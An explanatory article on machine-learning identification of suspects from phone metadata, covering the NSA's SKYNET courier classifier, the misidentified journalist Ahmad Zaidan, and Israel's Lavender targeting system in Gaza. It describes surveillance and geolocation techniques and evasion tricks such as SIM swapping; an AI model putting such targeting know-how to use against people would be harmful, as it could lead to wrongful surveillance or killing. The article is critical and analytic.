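# Machine-learning identification of suspects in intelligence programs

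## From phone records to a list of suspects

Machine-learning identification of suspects uses statistical models, trained on examples of known militants or couriers, to pick out other people who may belong to the same group. The models usually use phone records, often combined with data on travel and contacts. The best-documented case is SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The public knows about SKYNET from two sets of slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Journalists and researchers have since described similar systems in Israel and China.

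Almost everything about such programs is secret, so the source of each claim matters. A leaked slide shows what an agency told its own staff. An unnamed former operator can describe practices that no published document covers, but outsiders can do little to check his account. Governments choose what they disclose, and critics sometimes draw broad conclusions from little evidence.

### What a phone network records

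Phone companies keep records to connect calls and bill for them. For each call or text message, the network creates a call detail record with the calling number, the receiving number, the time and the duration. On a mobile network, the record can also include the cell tower that carried the call and separate identifiers for the handset and the SIM card, the small chip that ties a phone to a subscription. If someone moves a SIM card into a new handset, the same SIM identifier appears with a different handset identifier, so an analyst who has both can see the swap.

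This is all metadata, meaning data about a communication (who, when, where, how long) without its content. It includes location because a network must track roughly where every phone is to route calls to it, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out in *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location*. Phone companies can narrow the position further by comparing the signal at several towers, and often do so to send emergency services to a caller. A few months of such records will show where a phone is at night, which cities it travels between, and whom its user calls on arrival.

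Agencies follow people through selectors, which are identifiers such as a phone number, a SIM number or an email address. Section 702 is the law that lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Rachel Brand (2016), a member of the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programs, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a selector under this law has to be a specific communications facility and cannot be a name, a word or a phrase. To "task" a selector is to order collection on it. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, gives an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. In these statistics, a target is the person, group or foreign power that uses the selector, whereas the military uses the same word for someone it intends to attack.

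The link between the selector and its user is the weak point. People lend phones, sell them, share them within a family and carry several SIM cards at once. Some people under surveillance exploit this. Techdirt's *New Whistleblower Reveals NSA Picking Drone Targets Based On Bad Data* quotes a former US drone operator on targets who would go to a meeting, put all their SIM cards in a bag, mix them up and each leave with a different one. After such a meeting, the call records for each SIM card are still accurate, but the analyst is wrong about who is carrying it.

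### Three uses of the same records

**Contact chaining** starts from a known suspect and follows the calls outward. In April 2014, Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA from 1999 to 2005 and the CIA from 2006 to 2009, took part in a debate at Johns Hopkins University. *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security* (Jeffery, 2014), the student newspaper's account of the debate, reports that he put the number of terrorism-related queries at only 288 and said that these "seed numbers" had links to over 6,000 US numbers, or about twenty for every seed. A phone call can put someone on such a list, whatever the call was about. The method can also work very well. The Intercept, the news site that published the SKYNET slides, credits the CIA's analysis of calling patterns with tracking the courier who led the agency to Osama bin Laden's hiding place.

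**Pattern matching** looks for different people whose phone use resembles a suspect's, so it can flag someone who has never spoken to anyone on a watch list. The question in the SKYNET slides was whether analysts, given a handful of couriers' selectors, could find others that "behave similarly". This is the task for which an agency needs machine learning, and it is also the one where the connection between the evidence and the individual is weakest.

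**Geolocation** finds where a device is, starting from a selector that the agency already associates with a target. The NSA was doing this for troops well before SKYNET. The internal NSA newsletter item *GEOCELL Supports IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003) describes how the agency's geospatial office supported the invasion of Iraq by putting interactive maps of metadata on a web server that partners in the United States and in the field could consult.

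An agency may use contact chaining, pattern matching and geolocation on the same person, one after another, which is probably why public discussion tends to confuse them. But they fail in different ways. Contact chaining can flag someone as complicit because of a phone call, and pattern matching can flag someone as a member of a group because of how they live. Geolocation can get the phone's location wrong, or get it right when someone other than the suspect is carrying the phone.

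### How a classifier turns records into a flag

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into classes. To find couriers, analysts collect the phone records of people they believe are couriers and people they presume are not. They then reduce each phone's records to a few numbers, called features, such as trips per month or changes of SIM card. A program looks for a way to combine each phone's features into a single score that is high for the people labelled as couriers and low for the others.

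An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that training has settled on a simple weighted sum:

score = 0.2 × (trips between two cities in a month) + 0.3 × (SIM swaps in a month) + 0.4 × (share of calls that are incoming)

| Phone's user | Trips | SIM swaps | Share incoming | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lorry driver | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Courier who makes some calls | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
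| Courier who only takes calls | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. At a threshold of 1.2, the system flags both couriers and the lorry driver, who travels for a living and once bought a cheaper SIM card. At 1.5, it no longer flags the driver, but it also misses one of the couriers. A threshold of 1.35 would classify all four phones correctly, but among millions of phones, many drivers will score higher than many couriers, and no threshold will separate them cleanly. Where to set it depends on how many flagged people the agency has time to look at and what it intends to do to them, neither of which a computer can determine.

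Real classifiers use many more features and usually combine them in more complicated ways, but two points from the toy version still apply. First, a score measures how closely someone resembles the examples. A score of 1.9, or of 0.9 on a scale that stops at one, is not a probability, and how likely a flagged person is to be a courier also depends on how rare couriers are. Second, the labels come from people, so if the analysts were wrong about some of their known couriers, the program will learn to find more people like the ones they misidentified.

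### What may follow a flag

In the mildest case, an analyst treats a flag as a lead, looks up the selector, checks what else the agency has on it, and perhaps drops it. Otherwise, the agency may task the selector and begin collecting the user's calls and messages. ODNI describes fairly demanding rules for tasking under Section 702. The government must decide on each selector separately and record the facts behind each decision, and the Justice Department reviews every NSA targeting decision. But Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, whereas SKYNET used bulk call records from Pakistan, so the same checks may not have applied to SKYNET.

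A name may also go onto a watch list. Agencies across the US intelligence community share TIDE, the main US database of suspected terrorist identities, which held over one million names when The Intercept wrote about SKYNET. Identification can eventually lead to detention or killing. *Death By Metadata*, Pickens's summary of reporting on the NSA's role in drone warfare, describes night raids as well as strikes on whoever was holding a tracked phone.

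Mistakes become much more serious at later stages of the process, ranging from an analyst's wasted afternoon to a death. They can also affect the next model, because a person the agency has wrongly listed as a militant can be used as a labelled example to train it.

It is much harder to establish how far anyone has moved along this path because of a machine's score. The Intercept suggested only that people killed by US drones "may have been marked" by patterns in their phone data, and that is the journalists' inference. In what became known as signature strikes, the United States has also attacked people because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing their names, but a human watching a video feed can recognise such a pattern without a classifier.

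### "We kill people based on metadata"

The best-known official admission on the subject came from Hayden, in the same Johns Hopkins debate. His opponent, Georgetown law professor David Cole, had just quoted Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA: "If you have enough metadata, you don't really need content." Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA* confirms that Hayden was responding to this line. He called it "absolutely correct" and, as ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) quotes him, said, "We kill people based on metadata." He then added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." The Intercept left out the added sentence when it later quoted him.

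Hayden's phrase "this metadata" apparently referred to the records of Americans' phone calls, which the NSA was then collecting in bulk. He said that the agency kept them in a "lockbox" and could open it only under strict limits, to see which numbers had been in contact with a number connected to a terrorist. He was defending contact chaining. He denied that the NSA used the records to work out anyone's social network or patterns of behaviour, but his denial covered only Americans' records. The SKYNET slides list nearly the same things as measurements on Pakistani phones: "pattern of life, social network, and travel behavior."

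Hayden's remark does not prove that algorithms choose whom the United States kills, though people often cite it as proof. He had been out of government for five years when he made it, and he described no particular case. He also did not say whether metadata was used to select the people who were killed or only to locate them.

### Finding the phone and knowing the man

Two months earlier, in February 2014, Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald had published a report in The Intercept about how the NSA helps find people for drone strikes. Their main source was an unnamed former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs many of the US military's most secret missions. He said the CIA or the military would order a strike based on a mobile phone's activity and location, without confirming through agents or informants on the ground who was using it. "We're not going after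 people – we're going after their phones," he said, in a passage that Techdirt reproduces. A former Air Force drone sensor operator, Brandon Bryant, backed up his account, according to Latin Post (2014). The NSA declined to comment.

The documents that accompanied the report describe the technique. Under the GILGAMESH program, a drone carried a device that imitated a cell tower and forced the target's phone to connect to it. Schneier explains that the drone circled and measured the phone's signal strength at each point, which gave a rough distance. One distance places the phone somewhere on a circle around the drone, and distances measured from several places narrow down its location to a spot. The method fails if the user turns the phone off, and much of Yemen had no mobile coverage. The CIA had a similar system, SHENANIGANS, that gathered data from wireless routers and computers within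 range of an aircraft. According to an NSA document, the Wi-Fi networks of nearly every major town in Yemen were mapped.

The documents are good evidence that the NSA could find a phone, but the claim that strikes went ahead with nobody sure who was holding it rests mainly on the operator's word. He was not entirely hostile to the method. According to Pickens's summary, he said it had also eliminated terrorists and networks behind roadside bombs in Afghanistan. The report said that the NSA "identifies" targets this way, which is a poor choice of verb because most of what it went on to describe was locating them. Somebody had already decided that a SIM card belonged to a particular militant. The aircraft could locate the card to within a small area, but this added no evidence that the decision was right.

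An air strike in Takhar province, in northern Afghanistan, on 2 September 2010 shows the difference. US forces had received a tip about Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor there, and traced his phone calls to a number in Kabul (WEKU radio report, 2011). According to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, they came to believe that Amin now had this phone, which he had once called, and was using the name Zabet Amanullah. Months later, in the strike, missiles destroyed a car in a convoy and killed ten people.

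Both sides agree that the man known as Zabet Amanullah was among the dead. Clark (2011) argues in *The Takhar attack*, a study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, that he really was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was campaigning for a parliamentary candidate. She thought election coverage on Afghan television would have been enough to raise doubts. The tracking had worked, but it rested on a mistaken belief about who owned a number. In *Pretty Unreal*, Foust (2011) quotes a senior special forces officer as saying that his unit had not been tracking the names but "targeting the telephones." The military maintained that Amin and Amanullah were the same man, but Clark's study includes an interview with Amin, alive in Pakistan.

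## The suspicion score: what SKYNET computed

The two leaked sets of SKYNET slides have nearly the same title. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), subtitled "Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics", is the news site's copy of a briefing on the whole program. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), subtitled "Courier Detection via Machine Learning" and dated 5 June 2012, is a briefing on one experiment within it. The well-known error rates and the journalist's high score come from the courier briefing. The program briefing explains where the records came from and what analysts did with the results.

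The Intercept dates the program briefing to 2012, so the two briefings are probably only months apart. The American Civil Liberties Union's catalogue entry, *SKYNET* (2015), gives January 2007, which must be wrong because one slide covers journeys made in November 2011.

### Call records in bulk

SKYNET used records from Pakistan's phone companies. According to the program briefing, the NSA was acquiring call records "from major PK Telecom providers" through a new data feed called DEMONSPIT. The slides do not explain how the NSA got the records, so the companies may have cooperated or known nothing. The feed collected records in bulk, so it included the companies' ordinary customers along with any suspects. NSA computers converted the records to the same format as the agency's other call records, then condensed them into summaries for SKYNET to search.

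The briefing described SKYNET as a research effort. Five organisations from the agency's intelligence, research and technology directorates took part, with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners.

### Questions that analysts wrote by hand

Much of the program needed no machine learning. One slide maps a courier's rough route "as described by the targets", presumably in conversations that the NSA had intercepted. The map marks days of the week along the route and includes Waziristan, on the Afghan border, and a stop that was "probably" Faisalabad. The analysts turned this route into questions for the database. Who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month? Whom did the traveller call when he arrived? Who else was in the area at the time, and who left shortly afterwards? Who went to or from Peshawar every other Sunday?

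The system wrote each phone's movements as a "travel phrase", a list of the places where the phone had appeared in a given period. This let analysts answer such questions by searching. One phrase in the November 2011 report runs through Nowshera and Peshawar to Lahore, on a Thursday. An analyst could search for phrases that contain Peshawar and Lahore, much as one searches a document for two words.

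The analysts could then narrow the results by behaviour. Their list included:

- low use of the phone, with incoming calls only
- "excessive" swapping of SIM cards or handsets
- frequently powering the phone down or disconnecting it from the network
- overnight trips, visits to airports and travel on particular days of the week
- travelling companions and shared contacts

Each of these might interest someone looking for a courier. A man who only takes calls leaves fewer traces of whom he works for, and a phone that is off can't be used to locate a meeting. But people who are short of money also take calls without making any, and phones go dead where electricity is unreliable. The analysts were counting on the combination being rare among people with nothing to hide.

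"Courier machine learning models" is one entry in the same list. For the other entries, a person decides what counts as suspicious and the computer finds matching phones. In the courier experiment, the analysts supplied examples of couriers and left the computer to work out what set them apart.

The program briefing also treated it as suspicious for a phone to be "one or two hops" from a suspect or a tasked selector. This is contact chaining, which the courier team deliberately did not use.

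### Seven phones and 55 million

The people they were looking for were couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. The team had seven known examples, each consisting of a phone number paired with the number of a SIM card. Seven pairs need not mean seven men, since one courier may carry several SIM cards. The team would search about 55 million selectors, which was every selector the NSA had seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. (The Intercept wrote that analysts fed in 55 million "records", but one selector can have thousands of records.)

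The team computed 80 features for each phone. One was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, and on this measure the couriers travelled more than typical Pakistanis. Another was the average number of incoming voice calls per day. The slides do not list all 80, so nobody outside the agency can check how many measured travel, or whether any stood in for something like a person's occupation or home region.

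Before training a model, the team checked whether the couriers behaved alike. They used hierarchical clustering, which joins the two most similar phones into a group, then keeps joining the next most similar phones or groups until all of them form one tree. Phones with similar behaviour should end up on neighbouring branches, and the couriers' phones "mostly" did. The chart appears to show four phones labelled "Remote Comms" and three labelled "Local Comms", with one of the three apart from the others, among phones from the general population.

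### First attempt: distance from the average courier

The first detector used a centroid, which is the average of the known couriers on every feature. The closer a phone is to that average, the higher it scores.

Take the two invented couriers from the earlier example. Each makes three trips a month, they swap SIM cards two and three times, and incoming calls make up 0.5 and 1.0 of their totals. Their centroid is 3 trips, 2.5 swaps and a share of 0.75. The distance of any other phone from it is

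distance = √[(trips − 3)² + (swaps − 2.5)² + (share incoming − 0.75)²]

The lorry driver, with 4 trips, 1 swap and a share of 0.5, is 1.8 away. The shopkeeper, with 1 trip, no swaps and the same share, is 3.2 away. So the driver looks more like a courier than the shopkeeper does, although both are innocent.

The share of incoming calls hardly matters in this formula, because it can differ by at most 1 while the number of trips can differ by 10 or 20. Analysts can correct for this by normalising the features, which means rescaling them all to a similar range. The team tried the centroid with raw and normalised features, and with either all the features or only those labelled "outgoing", a label with no explanation in the slides.

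None of these versions worked well. In early experiments, the equal error rate was between 10% and 20%, measured at the threshold where the share of innocent phones wrongly flagged equals the share of couriers missed. Performance became "much worse" when the team compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence partners. The earlier comparison may have been too easy, since a foreign visitor's phone is simple to tell from a courier's.

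Averaging may also have been a poor choice for this group. If one courier makes two calls a day and another makes twenty, their average is eleven, which may be what an ordinary person makes. The "remote" and "local" phones could easily have differed in this way, and a detector built on their average would then be based on a calling pattern that no courier had.

### Second attempt: a random forest

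The team then tried a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone's features that ends in a classification. The computer chooses the questions that best separate the known couriers from everyone else in the training examples.

Here are three invented trees:

- **Tree A:** Does the phone make more than two trips a month? If so, does it have at least two SIM swaps? If both answers are yes, the tree votes "courier".
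- **Tree B:** Are more than 80% of its calls incoming? If so, the tree votes "courier".
- **Tree C:** Does it have any SIM swaps? If so, does it make more than two trips? If both answers are yes, the tree votes "courier".

The score is the share of trees that vote "courier". The table adds two new people to the four from the earlier example.

| Phone's user | Trips | SIM swaps | Share incoming | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Score |
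|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | no | no | no | 0 |
| Grandmother who only takes calls | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | no | yes | no | 0.33 |
| Lorry driver | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | no | no | yes | 0.33 |
| Travelling salesman | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | yes | no | yes | 0.67 |
| Courier who makes some calls | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | yes | no | yes | 0.67 |
| Courier who only takes calls | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

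Tree B alone would flag the grandmother, but the other two outvote it. This works only if the trees make different mistakes, so the method trains each tree on a different random sample of the examples and bases each question on one of a few randomly chosen features. A real forest usually has hundreds of trees.

A tree can also learn combinations of features that a centroid cannot. In Tree A, SIM swaps raise someone's suspicion score only if he also travels. But the salesman still gets the same score as the first courier, and adding trees will not separate them unless they differ on some feature.

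### The test and its results

A model has to be tested on cases it was not trained on, and the team had only seven pairs, so they used a common method called cross-validation. They set one pair aside, trained the forest to distinguish the other six from randomly chosen Pakistani selectors, and then checked how highly it scored the pair they had set aside. They repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison, they used 100,000 random selectors, all of which they assumed belonged to innocent people.

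The result depends on the threshold. The team lowered the threshold until the forest caught half of the couriers, then counted how many random selectors scored above it. At this 50% miss rate, the false alarm rate was 0.18%, or 180 of the 100,000 random selectors. According to the slide's heading, the algorithms could find couriers at very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

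The team then looked for more training examples. They searched Anchory, evidently a store of the agency's written reports, for reports containing both the word "courier" and "S2I11", which looks like the code of an NSA office. They took the selectors from these reports, removed any that were not mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides do not include the number of selectors added or the criteria for an interesting travel pattern. There is also no sign that anyone checked whether each selector belonged to a courier, and a number can appear in a report about a courier because he once phoned it. With these selectors in the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, which would still mean about 4,400 false alarms among 55 million selectors.

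The team also ran the random forest on all 55 million selectors. The correct classification was unknown for almost all of them, so the team counted how many of the highest-scoring selectors the NSA had already tasked.

| Training data | Method | False alarms at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasked selectors in top 100 | Tasked selectors in top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
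| Known couriers | Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Known couriers | Centroid, "outgoing" features | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
| Known couriers | Random forest | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 1 | 5 |
| Known couriers plus Anchory selectors | Random forest | 0.008% | 1/14 | 6 | 21 |

The first row is the baseline: picking phones at random means flagging half of all innocent phones to catch half of the couriers. The centroid on "outgoing" features did barely better, flagging 43%. The forest's rate was more than 200 times lower. It apparently used the same "outgoing" features, so the improvement came from the method rather than from better information about the phones.

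The mean reciprocal rank measures how near the top of the list the couriers came. A courier in first place counts as 1, one in second place as 1/2, one in hundredth place as 1/100, and the measure is the average of these numbers. A few very high places raise it far more than a generally good showing. If the team averaged over the seven pairs, a result of 1/9.9 means that no courier ever came first, because a single first place would have made the average at least 1/7. By this measure, the extra examples from Anchory made the forest slightly worse, even though the false alarm rate improved. On their summary slide, the team reported the second forest's false alarm rate of 0.008% alongside the first forest's mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10".

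The counts of tasked selectors are the only evidence of how the forest performed outside the small test. By chance, the top 100 would contain 0.13 tasked selectors, which implies that the NSA was already monitoring about one in every 780 of the phones. The forest's top 100 contained 6, which the team called a 46-fold improvement. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for this, but a tasked selector does not necessarily belong to a courier. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list of high scorers included people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The forest seems to have been good at finding the sort of person the NSA was already watching, for whatever reason. The NSA was not watching 479 of the top 500. The team had looked at some of these people and found "interesting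 travel patterns", which is to be expected because the forest selected for unusual travel.

It is disputed how far a test on seven phones can support such figures. The team itself called the results "preliminary" and wrote that the number of tasked selectors near the top was "hopefully indicative" of good performance "in the wild".

### What happened to a high score

In the program briefing, SKYNET's search results go to an analyst. One slide calls for a "human in the loop" to analyse the travel reports, evaluate them, add value and set priorities. Other slides describe how the analyst looks for routes and meeting places that several suspicious phones have in common. He then runs a "cell soak" on each meeting place, which seems to mean collecting every selector that used the local tower during the meeting. He checks these selectors for shared contacts and shared handsets, looks for a "sidekick"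 who travels with the suspected courier, and repeats the procedure with any new selectors he finds.

This involves much more checking than the phrase "suspicion score" suggests. It also generates more suspects, since anyone who was near the tower at the relevant time becomes a candidate for the next round. Nearly all of the checking relies on more metadata. The slides do not mention anyone listening to a call or asking an informant, though analysts may well have done both later.

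Neither briefing gives a score above which the NSA would act, or describes what happened to any of the top 500. The courier briefing describes an experiment, and it is unclear whether the agency ever used that forest in its daily work. Most importantly, neither briefing connects a score to a drone strike. The Intercept inferred that connection. The worry is reasonable, but an agency hunting for al-Qaeda's leaders has good reason to leave a courier alive and follow him, as the CIA did with bin Laden's courier. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the information SKYNET produced.

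### The case of Ahmad Zaidan

The courier briefing names one person. A slide near the end identifies the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN", where "PROB" appears to mean "probably". The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera, next to a photograph and a number from the TIDE database.

Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, a Syrian, was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, written a book about him in Arabic and covered the wedding of bin Laden's son. Al-Qaeda also used him to reach the public. In 2002, a man with his face half covered handed him a cassette of bin Laden speaking, and in 2004, someone left another tape in an envelope at his office gate.

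The government had almost certainly listed the journalist before SKYNET produced his name. As The Intercept pointed out, the number from the database indicates that the government already had a file on him. People often say instead that an algorithm decided he was a terrorist, and The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the NSA's software had selected him for a watch list based on his metadata. The forest gave a selector a high score for resembling couriers' phones, and someone then matched the selector, with some uncertainty, to the journalist. The label "member of al-Qaeda" cannot have come from the score, because the forest was not trained to detect membership. The briefing contains no evidence for the label, and neither the NSA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would explain it.

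Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. In a statement through Al Jazeera, he called it "an absurd distortion of the truth" to infer a journalist's affiliations from his contacts, call logs or sources. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) agreed and warned against treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism in a country where reporters routinely interview militants. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, called Zaidan "a first class journalist" and said that by this standard any reporter who had spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan asked why nobody doubted Western reporters who had met bin Laden, and pointed out that he had published his interviews and lived openly in Islamabad.

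On this reading, SKYNET made a predictable mistake, because a reporter who covers militants travels to the cities where they are and talks to people who are careful with their phones. The emptywheel blog post *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* also argues that the NSA would have trouble learning from such mistakes. A learning system needs feedback on whether its matches were right, and if the government kills someone without finding out who he was, no correction goes back into the training data. The general point is sound, though the post offers no evidence that this happened with SKYNET.

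The other reading is that the forest did what its builders wanted. In *Declassified and released al-Qa’ida document mentions Al-Jazeera’s Ahmed Zaidan*, Sandee (2015) argued that Zaidan was "a trusted conduit" for al-Qaeda's new material and therefore a legitimate target for US intelligence, by which he evidently meant surveillance. He relied on one of the files US forces took from bin Laden's house in 2011. In it, two al-Qaeda leaders discuss a programme that Zaidan was planning for the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, and one suggests asking for his opinion. An agency looking for bin Laden had an obvious interest in a man to whom bin Laden's people delivered tapes. Bin Laden himself warned in May 2010 that someone might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", and might hide a tracking chip in their belongings.

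But Sandee did not think this made Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, and other letters from the house suggest that he was not one. In August 2010, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for the documentary and to offer any further input only "in an indirect way", because the programme would fail if al-Qaeda got involved in the details. He also did not want Zaidan to interview his family. Bin Laden would have had little need for such tact if Zaidan had been a subordinate rather than a useful reporter.

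The second label, membership in the Muslim Brotherhood, is less clear-cut. Zaidan argued that nobody could belong to both al-Qaeda and the Brotherhood because the two were sworn enemies. Sandee replied that many former Syrian members of the Brotherhood had joined al-Qaeda. In August 2025, Syria's new government made Zaidan media adviser to the president, and Jordan Daily reported that analysts saw this as a possible opening to the Brotherhood, or at least to "one of its former figures". If he was a Brotherhood figure, the NSA may have had some basis for the second label, but that would not support the first, membership in al-Qaeda.

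Both readings are partly right, because they concern different questions. Zaidan was in contact with al-Qaeda's leaders, as he had said on television, but there is no public evidence that he worked for them. The forest could not distinguish an al-Qaeda courier from a journalist covering the group, because it had only the features of his phone use, and the two may travel and take calls in similar ways. The slides also do not show which of the 80 features raised his score, so his journalism may have had little to do with it. He may have scored highly just because of the days on which he travelled between Peshawar and Lahore.

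The courier team presented Zaidan among their findings, just before a slide that counted tasked selectors and concluded that the team was "on the right track". If they took his score as a success, they were using his file to validate the model. Anyone who later used the score to support the file would have been reasoning in a circle. Zaidan, who went on to sue the US government, was more concerned with what others might do with the label. "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," he told The Intercept, adding that somebody else might now kill him and let America take the blame.

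## Rating a whole population: Lavender in Gaza and the IJOP in Xinjiang

Two later systems covered whole populations, and the accounts of both include what happened to the people they flagged, which the SKYNET briefings do not. Lavender is an Israeli military system for finding members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the two largest armed groups in Gaza. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police data system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most of the country's Uyghurs live.

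### What six officers said about Lavender

The public account of Lavender comes mainly from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and, according to Common Dreams, had first-hand experience using AI to generate assassination targets. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

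The officers said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it identified as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and marked them and their homes for possible air strikes. This was roughly one in sixty of Gaza's residents, who numbered a little over two million.

According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to check why Lavender had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. The army allowed this although it knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

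That figure comes from an internal check that the officers described and no outsider has audited. It is the share of marked people who were not militants, which is different from a false-positive rate. On a list of 37,000, that share would be 3,700 people. One of Abraham's sources, whom Common Dreams quotes, defended accepting the errors, saying that there is no time in a war to build a case against every target.

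Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* reports that, according to two of the officers, they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant in the early weeks. The army authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in a strike on a single commander, according to the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database. Strikes on junior militants usually used unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house because, one officer said, nobody wanted to waste expensive bombs on "unimportant people".

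Such allowances make a wrong identification much deadlier. If Lavender marked the wrong man and the army bombed his home under an allowance of 20, the strike could kill 21 people, none of them militants.

### Learning from the people an army already suspects

Some evidence for the classifier that the officers described comes from the Israeli military itself. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology.

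The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for cases where an agency knows some members of a group but has no list of people who are definitely outside it. It treats everyone who is not a known militant as unknown, and allows for the possibility that some of them may be militants the army has not found. SKYNET's courier team, by contrast, assumed that its random selectors were innocent.

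Suppose that 200 residents of a town have the same pattern of calls, contacts and movements, and that 10 of them, or 5%, are known militants. If the army has identified only one in ten of all militants, the group probably contains about 100, so each member has a 50% chance of being one. If the army has identified half of all militants, the group probably contains about 20, and the chance is 10%.

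The phone records are identical in both cases, so the difference between 50% and 10% comes entirely from an estimate of how many militants the army has yet to find, a number it cannot look up. The calculation also assumes that the known militants are typical of the rest. If the army mostly knows about the careless ones, civilians who use their phones in the same way will get high scores and careful militants will get low ones.

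Human Rights Watch wrote that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This is harsh on a standard statistical method, but the method does depend on the two guesses, and there is no public information about how Unit 8200 made them. The unit may have skipped the correction and ranked people by resemblance, in which case a rating of 80 would mean only that someone ranked above people rated 79. Both interpretations appear in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026). Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, describes the rating as a probability of belonging to or being close to a militant group, while Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, describes it as a statistical "likeness" converted to a scale.

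According to the reports that Human Rights Watch reviewed, military officers set the rating threshold. They also had to decide who counted as a known militant. Fortune's summary of the investigation includes a complaint that the training data contained civil defence workers, who do rescue work. Civil defence in Gaza comes under a Hamas-run government, which may explain why they were included. A model trained on them would tend to give high ratings to other people who live and work as rescuers do.

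### When everyone changes address

The inputs to Lavender are secret. Drawing on journalists' investigations, Rehak writes that the data Israel holds on Gaza includes phone locations, intercepted communications and metadata, payments, video surveillance, drone footage and family relations. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, gives a better clue to what might raise someone's rating. It describes a "target machine" very similar to Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch, the signs of suspicion in the book include social connections, sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

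The last of these may have been a reasonable clue in peacetime. But on 13 October 2023, the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Human Rights Watch points out that people in wartime may also change numbers or devices as their access to networks changes, and GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* adds that someone may borrow a relative's handset or move repeatedly to survive.

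An evacuation order can make changes of address much weaker evidence that someone is a militant. Suppose that before the war, 20% of militants and 2% of other people changed address twice in six months. Moving twice would then be ten times as common among militants, so it would make sense for a model to give it some weight. Suppose that after the evacuation order, the figures are 90% and 75%. Moving twice is now only 1.2 times as common among militants, so it is almost worthless as evidence. A model trained on the earlier data would still treat it as a strong sign, and would raise the ratings of hundreds of thousands of people who had followed the army's orders to move.

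This would have happened only if Lavender used changes of address and nobody retrained it after the war began. Neither is known to be true. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use, but an army might not disclose one.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first replied in an April 2024 statement to the Guardian. It denied having any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or makes predictions about who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

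Fourteen months earlier, a Unit 8200 official had presented a tool "for finding new terrorists," which is hard to reconcile with the statement. The two are compatible if Lavender is a database and a separate program produces the ratings, but the statement denied that the IDF used any such program.

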